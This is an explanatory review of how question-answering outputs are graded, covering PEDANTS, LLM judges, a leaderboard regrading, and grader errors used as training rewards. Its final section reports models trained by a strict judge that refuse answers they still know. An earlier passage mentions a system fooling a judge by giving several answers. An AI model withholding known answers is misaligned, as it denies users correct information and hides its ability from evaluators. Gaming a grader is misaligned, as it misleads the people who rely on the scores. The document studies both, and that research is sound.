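PEDANTS agreed with people on about 90% of answers under the alias rule but only 75% under the rule on numbers. Over 80% of the 30 number errors the researchers examined involved date formats, such as "02/2018" for "Feb, 2018". These should be easy to fix, since a few lines of code can convert dates to a single format before grading.

PEDANTS has more trouble with synonyms. For a question about how to make a phone's battery last longer, the gold answer is "Dim the screen brightness". PEDANTS often rejects "Reduce display luminosity", which means the same but shares no words with the gold answer.

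PEDANTS is also weak on irrelevant information, where a candidate answer can repeat much of the gold answer and still be wrong. In an example from the *Jeopardy!* set, a clue quotes a speech about seeing the promised land, and the gold answer is "Martin Luther King". A contestant added "in 'I had a dream'". The show first accepted this, then reversed the ruling because the quotation is from a different speech. The contestant's answer contains every word of the gold answer, so its recall is 1.

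The *Jeopardy!* set has 504 answers from J! Archive, a fan site that records the show's games. Half are right answers that the host rejected but a panel later accepted. The other half are wrong answers chosen because they share the most words with the gold answer. This makes the set deliberately hard for any method that counts shared words.

CFMatch had reported the best agreement of any method on its set of expert rulings, but PANDA agreed with the experts on 46.4% of the 504 answers, below the 50% expected from guessing. PANDA's scores imply that it accepted about 18 of the 252 right answers and 36 of the 252 wrong ones. GPT-4 had the highest agreement, at 53.2%, which is also within the range of chance for a test of this size.

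Li and colleagues examined 45 cases that all seven of the methods they compared got wrong. One clue described a 19th-century entry on "this capital" by the anarchist Peter Kropotkin. The gold answer was Moscow, but the panel accepted a contestant's answer of Saint Petersburg because it was the capital until 1918 and Kropotkin lived from 1842 to 1921. Saint Petersburg was arguably the better answer, since Moscow wasn't the capital in the 19th century. In another case, contestants had to name the third-largest planet. The gold answer was Neptune, which has more mass, but Uranus has the larger diameter. Grading either answer correctly requires facts that are in neither the question nor the gold answer.

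### Tests by other researchers

Soh and Zhao (2024), in *A Step Towards Mixture of Grader*, compared PEDANTS with exact match, token F1 and other text-based scores. PEDANTS had the highest correlation with the reference grades, at 0.77. It was designed mainly for short answers, but surprisingly it did worse than exact match on short answers such as names and numbers, and better on essays and long paragraphs. The evidence is thin because OpenAI's o1-preview model, rather than people, wrote all 359 test items and supplied the reference grades, including 0.8 out of 1 for "Pariss" as the capital of France.

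*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human grades for a different task, ranking two to four answers to the same question from best to worst. The questions came from ANTIQUE and TREC-DL-NF, and many had no single factual answer. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. PEDANTS scored 0.38 on ANTIQUE and 0.48 on TREC-DL-NF, so it ordered about 69% and 74% of pairs correctly. The grader trained by Bulian and colleagues did about as well, with 70% and 73%. A language model that ranked all the answers at once reached 81% and 83%. PEDANTS was built to judge one answer at a time, so these results mainly show that it is a poor choice for ranking long, open-ended answers.

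Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used logistic regression to build another grader that needs little computing power, but didn't compare it with PEDANTS. Its only two inputs are whether the gold answer appears word for word in the candidate and the output of a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 3,000 human-graded answers, the grader was right 84.5% of the time, against 83.6% for GPT-4o. (The abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match the results table.) An NLI model can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the gold answer, which PEDANTS struggles to do, but it is much larger than PEDANTS.

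Li has since moved toward larger graders too. In June 2025, the software package that includes PEDANTS added RewardBert, a neural network for grading short and long answers, according to the package's GitHub page, *QA-Evaluation-Metrics* (zli12321).

### Right answers missing from the list

Rule 7 allows any right answer, even one that isn't on the list. PEDANTS can't apply this rule reliably, because its only input is the question, the reference answer and the system's answer. Asked when the Warriors won the championship, a system might say "2022", which is right, or "2016", when they lost the final. Neither year shares a word with the reference answer, "2015, 2017", and nothing in the question favours one over the other. The researchers' own instructions to GPT-4 mistakenly give "2016" as an example of a right answer under rule 7.

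The researchers used PEDANTS's own rule predictor to count how often each rule applied in the test sets. The predictor never chose rule 7, so the appendix reports that the rule never occurs, which the researchers take as a sign that it isn't useful. But the test sets may well contain answers that fall under rule 7, since recognising them takes knowledge that the predictor lacks.

In a later study, *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into eight classes, including one for right answers that differ in meaning from the gold answer. Human annotators put 235 of 999 answers from GPT-4o in this class, along with 102 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 242 from Qwen3-8B. The share is probably higher than usual because the questions came from multiple-choice tests, and such questions may have many right answers without the listed options.

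The same study introduced a grader called CAP (Context-Aware Precision). It turns the question and each answer into a statement, then uses an NLI model to check whether each statement follows from the other. In each direction, the score D is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, plus 0.3 times the probability that the two are unrelated. CAP then combines the two directions:

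$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(\text{gold} \to \text{candidate}) + 0.15\,D(\text{candidate} \to \text{gold})$$

CAP put answers from different classes in the intended order 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the best of the five other metrics tested. But those five (BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore and COMET) are general measures of text similarity. Yotkova and colleagues didn't test PEDANTS, so it isn't known whether CAP or PEDANTS is better.

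The weights also favour incomplete answers. "2021" follows from "Jan 20, 2021", but not the other way round. With a perfect NLI model, "2021" would score 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90, when the gold answer is the full date. The full date would score only about 0.41 if the gold answer were "2021". The trivia rules treat dates the opposite way. The results show the same bias towards incomplete answers, with partial answers averaging 0.84 and complete answers with correct extra detail averaging 0.50.

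CAP does no better with the answers that rule 7 is meant to accept. Right answers that differed in meaning from the gold answer averaged 0.37, slightly below answers that combined the gold answer with a false claim (0.39). Yotkova and colleagues note, for example, that Jupiter and Mars may both be right answers to a question although neither follows from the other.

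## Do language-model judges solve the problem, and how far can grading errors change claims about AI?

A large language model can draw on many synonyms and facts that PEDANTS lacks, so it should make a better grader. Li and colleagues compared seven graders and found that GPT-4 was the most reliable, both at agreeing with people on single answers and at ranking systems, and that PEDANTS came second.

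### The case for LLM judges

In *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Ho, Boudin and colleagues had eight language models answer questions about passages from four datasets. They graded 1,288 of the answers by hand and measured how closely each automatic grader's verdicts correlated with their own.

| Grader | Average correlation with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.847 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 |
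| Mistral 7B | 0.653 |
| Token F1, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.359 |
| Exact match | 0.174 |

Even the weakest judge did much better than text matching, which fails badly when models answer in full sentences. On one dataset, an older version of Mistral 7B scored 1.2% under exact match and 57.9% under the best judge.

Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions but dropped 39, almost a fifth, because the gold answer was wrong. Their results therefore show only how well judges grade when the gold answer is correct.

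Chandak and colleagues tested how much the gold answer helps a judge. On hard mathematics problems, they measured judges' agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the gold answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the gold answer, so having the answer affected agreement far more than model size did.

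They also took questions from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, removed the options and had people grade four models' answers. Recent judges that were given the gold answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Without the gold answer, even strong judges were too lenient, and over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

These results apply only to questions with a single right answer that is clear without the options, and filtering for such questions removed more than half of the set. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a system could fool a judge by giving several answers at once. Quizbowl prevents this by counting only the first answer.

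### Where judges fail

Li and colleagues examined 63 mistakes by each of their seven graders. GPT-4 was sometimes too lenient about specificity. It accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question called for a full date, and treated "Central Germany" and "Western Europe" as equivalent. Prometheus 2 was often too strict. It rejected "four" as the number of albums Talking Heads had recorded by November 1980 because the gold answer was "four albums". It also rejected "No." with a full stop when the gold answer was "No".

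Those judges are now old. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including newer ones, for a different weakness. It examined how they grade when the gold answer contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each gold answer with a wrong one. The replacement was either another answer of the same type from the dataset (a random swap) or a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). Each judge then graded one sentence that stated the original answer and one that stated the replacement, and was supposed to accept whichever matched the gold answer it had been given.

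The table shows each judge's largest drop in accuracy on any of the four datasets, in percentage points.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Most of the largest drops were on SciQ, a set of school science questions. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the sentences that matched the new gold answer. Telling it to rely only on the gold answer reduced its drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. When Lee and colleagues instead replaced the gold answer with the judge's own answer to the question, the drop almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often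 didn't when the gold answer differed from their own.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether the judge is meant to check answers against the gold answer or against the facts. In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and a swap has changed the gold answer from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge that rejects "Bing Russell" is right about the facts, even though that response matches the gold answer. Random swaps are also stranger than most real errors in a dataset, so the plausible swaps better show how a judge would behave in ordinary use. Still, a judge that overrules bad gold answers will also overrule good ones when its information is wrong or out of date, and the final score doesn't show how often it did either.

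GPT-5 had nearly overcome this problem, but GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, did badly on another test. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had five small models answer 100 medical questions in French. A physician and several LLM judges each decided whether the 500 answers were equivalent to the gold answers. The physician accepted 150 answers (30%). The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.1 accepted 63 (12.6%), MedGemma 27B, a medical model, accepted 207 (41.4%), and Phi-3.5-mini, a much smaller model, accepted 409 (81.8%). The average score for the same answers could therefore range from 13% to 82%, depending on the judge.

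GPT-5.1 agreed with the physician on 76.6% of answers, but a grader that rejected everything would have agreed on 70%. GPT-5.1 rejected 102 of the 150 answers that the physician accepted. It was also stricter with some models than with others, as these counts per 100 answers show.

| Answering model | Physician accepted | GPT-5.1 accepted | Both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37 | 22 | 15 |
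| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| LLaMA 13B, with medical training | 29 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen 4B, with medical training | 15 | 10 | 6 |

The physician accepted almost twice as many answers from the medically trained LLaMA as from the medically trained Qwen, but GPT-5.1 accepted one fewer from LLaMA than from Qwen. Belmadani and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 tends to reject short answers. Their figures don't support this well, because GPT-5.1 rejected about 72% of the acceptable answers from both LLaMA, whose answers averaged 121 characters, and Gemma, whose answers averaged 1,853.

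Some of GPT-5.1's rejections may have been reasonable. One question asks how to perform an indirect laryngoscopy, and the gold answer is with a mirror or a nasofibroscope (a thin flexible camera). The physician accepted an answer from Gemma that recommends an otoscope, an instrument for examining ears, and mentions neither of the correct tools, at least in the shortened form the paper prints. A second clinician regraded only ten answers and agreed with the physician on nine.

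The best-documented failure in recent models is therefore uneven strictness in a specialist field. Neither 2026 study separately tested whether newer judges still accept a year in place of a full date.

### When errors change a ranking

Suppose a system's true accuracy is a. The grader rejects a share FN of its right answers (the false negative rate) and accepts a share FP of its wrong ones (the false positive rate). The system's observed accuracy is then, on average:

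$$\text{observed} = a(1-FN) + (1-a)FP = FP + a(1-FN-FP)$$

If a grader's false-negative rate (FN) and false-positive rate (FP) are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the better system still has the higher expected score, but the gap between two systems is multiplied by 1 − FN − FP. With 10% false negatives and 5% false positives, a 4-point lead becomes 3.4 points, and detecting it takes roughly 40% more questions.

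If a grader's error rates differ between systems, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer, but rejects 10% of one system's correct answers and 2% of another's. If the first system has a true accuracy of 80% and the second 76%, they score 72.0% and 74.5%. The weaker system scores higher because the grader is more likely to accept correct answers written in its style. At this level of accuracy, a difference of about five percentage points in false negative rates is enough to cancel out a true lead of four points.

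Exact match produced a much larger reversal in the tests by Ho and colleagues. On DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic, it scored the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 at 18.1% and the 72-billion-parameter version at 13.9%. The best judge in those tests scored the two models at 48.5% and 78.3%, respectively.

Researchers can correct for such errors if they know the rates. Solving the equation for a gives:

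$$a = \frac{\text{observed} - FP}{1-FN-FP}$$

For the stronger system in the example, this is 0.72/0.9, or 80%. Estimating the rates requires grading a sample of answers from every system by hand, since a rate measured on one system may not hold for another.

### A leaderboard regraded

Human grading changed the winner in two tracks of the EfficientQA contest. A later correction affected far more systems, on a public leaderboard that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran for models anyone can download. One part of the leaderboard tested models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems. A model had to end each answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program extracted the answer and compared it with the gold answer.

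The program couldn't read many answers in formats other than the required one, including those in the box that mathematicians often draw around a result. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and did the same with "k = 1" and "1". In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user called ChuckMcSneed pointed out that the model's mathematics score was suspiciously low. Leaderboard staff replied that the model hadn't followed the required format, and that even mathematically correct answers didn't count without it.

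In February 2025, the company replaced the program with a better one, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely. On the overall leaderboard, which included other tests, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

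Math-Verify uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so better grading doesn't require an LLM judge when answers have a regular form. The old scores measured whether a model could both solve a problem and follow a format, which made them misleading as a measure of mathematical ability alone.

### What a factuality score depends on

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a revised version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with the gold answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper that uses SimpleQA, prints a version of the judge's instructions. Under these instructions, an answer is correct if it gives the same information as the gold answer and doesn't contradict it. An incomplete answer is incorrect, while one that is "too vague to make a factual claim" counts as not attempted. Incomplete and vague answers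 are hard to tell apart, and a quizbowl moderator would ask the player to be more specific.

The headline score is called F1, but it isn't token F1. It is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the share it gets right among those it attempts. If C is the share correct and N the share not attempted, this simplifies to:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2-N}$$

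Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, and doesn't attempt 20%. Its F1 is 55.6%. If the judge instead grades a third of the incorrect answers as "not attempted", F1 rises to 58.8%, even though the model hasn't answered any more questions correctly. The score therefore depends partly on how the judge grades vague answers.

*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, reports that its judge too often marked wrong answers as not attempted. On one model's answers, the judge agreed with human experts about which of the two labels to use only 75.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.6% after the researchers added three examples of wrong answers to the judge's instructions.

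To find other weak points, *SimpleQA Verified* had a judge grade each answer ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random. It found several recurring patterns among the answers whose grades kept changing, and revised the grading instructions to address them. This test identifies borderline answers but doesn't measure how often the judge errs in normal use, when its output is less random. Comparing two published scores fairly therefore requires the same questions, judge and instructions.

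### Grading as a training signal

Grading errors can also change the models themselves, because developers use graders in training. Si and colleagues found that adding aliases to the training data sometimes helped. A grader has more influence in reinforcement learning, where it scores every response the model writes and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, a group that includes Boyd-Graber, studied this for long answers such as explanations. They used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, four in this case, and the grader gives each one a reward r. The method then computes how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations:

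$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Because of the division, rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 have the same effect as rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Small, meaningless differences in a grader's scores can therefore push the model hard in the wrong direction.

The researchers compared four rewards:

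- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the response and a reference answer share in the same order.
- BERTScore compares the embeddings of the two texts.
- GRM-LLaMA-3B is a reward model with about three billion parameters that learned from 80,000 examples of preferred and rejected responses. It doesn't use a reference answer.
- PrefBERT, their own grader, has 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 responses with ratings from 1 to 5. It compares the response with the reference answer but doesn't see the question.

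They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 then rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage that received at least a 4.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.9 | 53.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8 | 40.7 |
| BERTScore | 6.5 | 47.9 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 65.7 | 71.6 |
| PrefBERT | 65.4 | 70.7 |

By this measure, training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse. PrefBERT did about as well as a reward model 20 times its size, and both models trained with PrefBERT beat an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 59.1%.

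These results rely on an LLM judge, and such judges tend to favour long responses. Human raters found the models trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B wordy, so GPT-4 probably overrated them. But human raters also preferred the models trained with PrefBERT to those trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, which supports the main finding.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what a model learns from a judge's mistakes. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Most of the judges didn't see the gold answers.

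When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model memorised it, but its answers to new questions barely changed. Rejecting correct answers to a whole kind of question affected new questions much more. A strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, so these answers earned 1/12 on average, much less than "I don't know". On questions outside the training set, Llama 3.1 8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before training. It still knew nearly all of them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

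The model's overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" answers didn't reveal the problem, because it refused fewer questions of other kinds. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. A more lenient setting prevented it, but the model then hardly learned to abstain and gave more wrong answers. When Yue and Vance showed the judge the gold answers, the trained models refused none of the questions about capitals that they had answered correctly before training.
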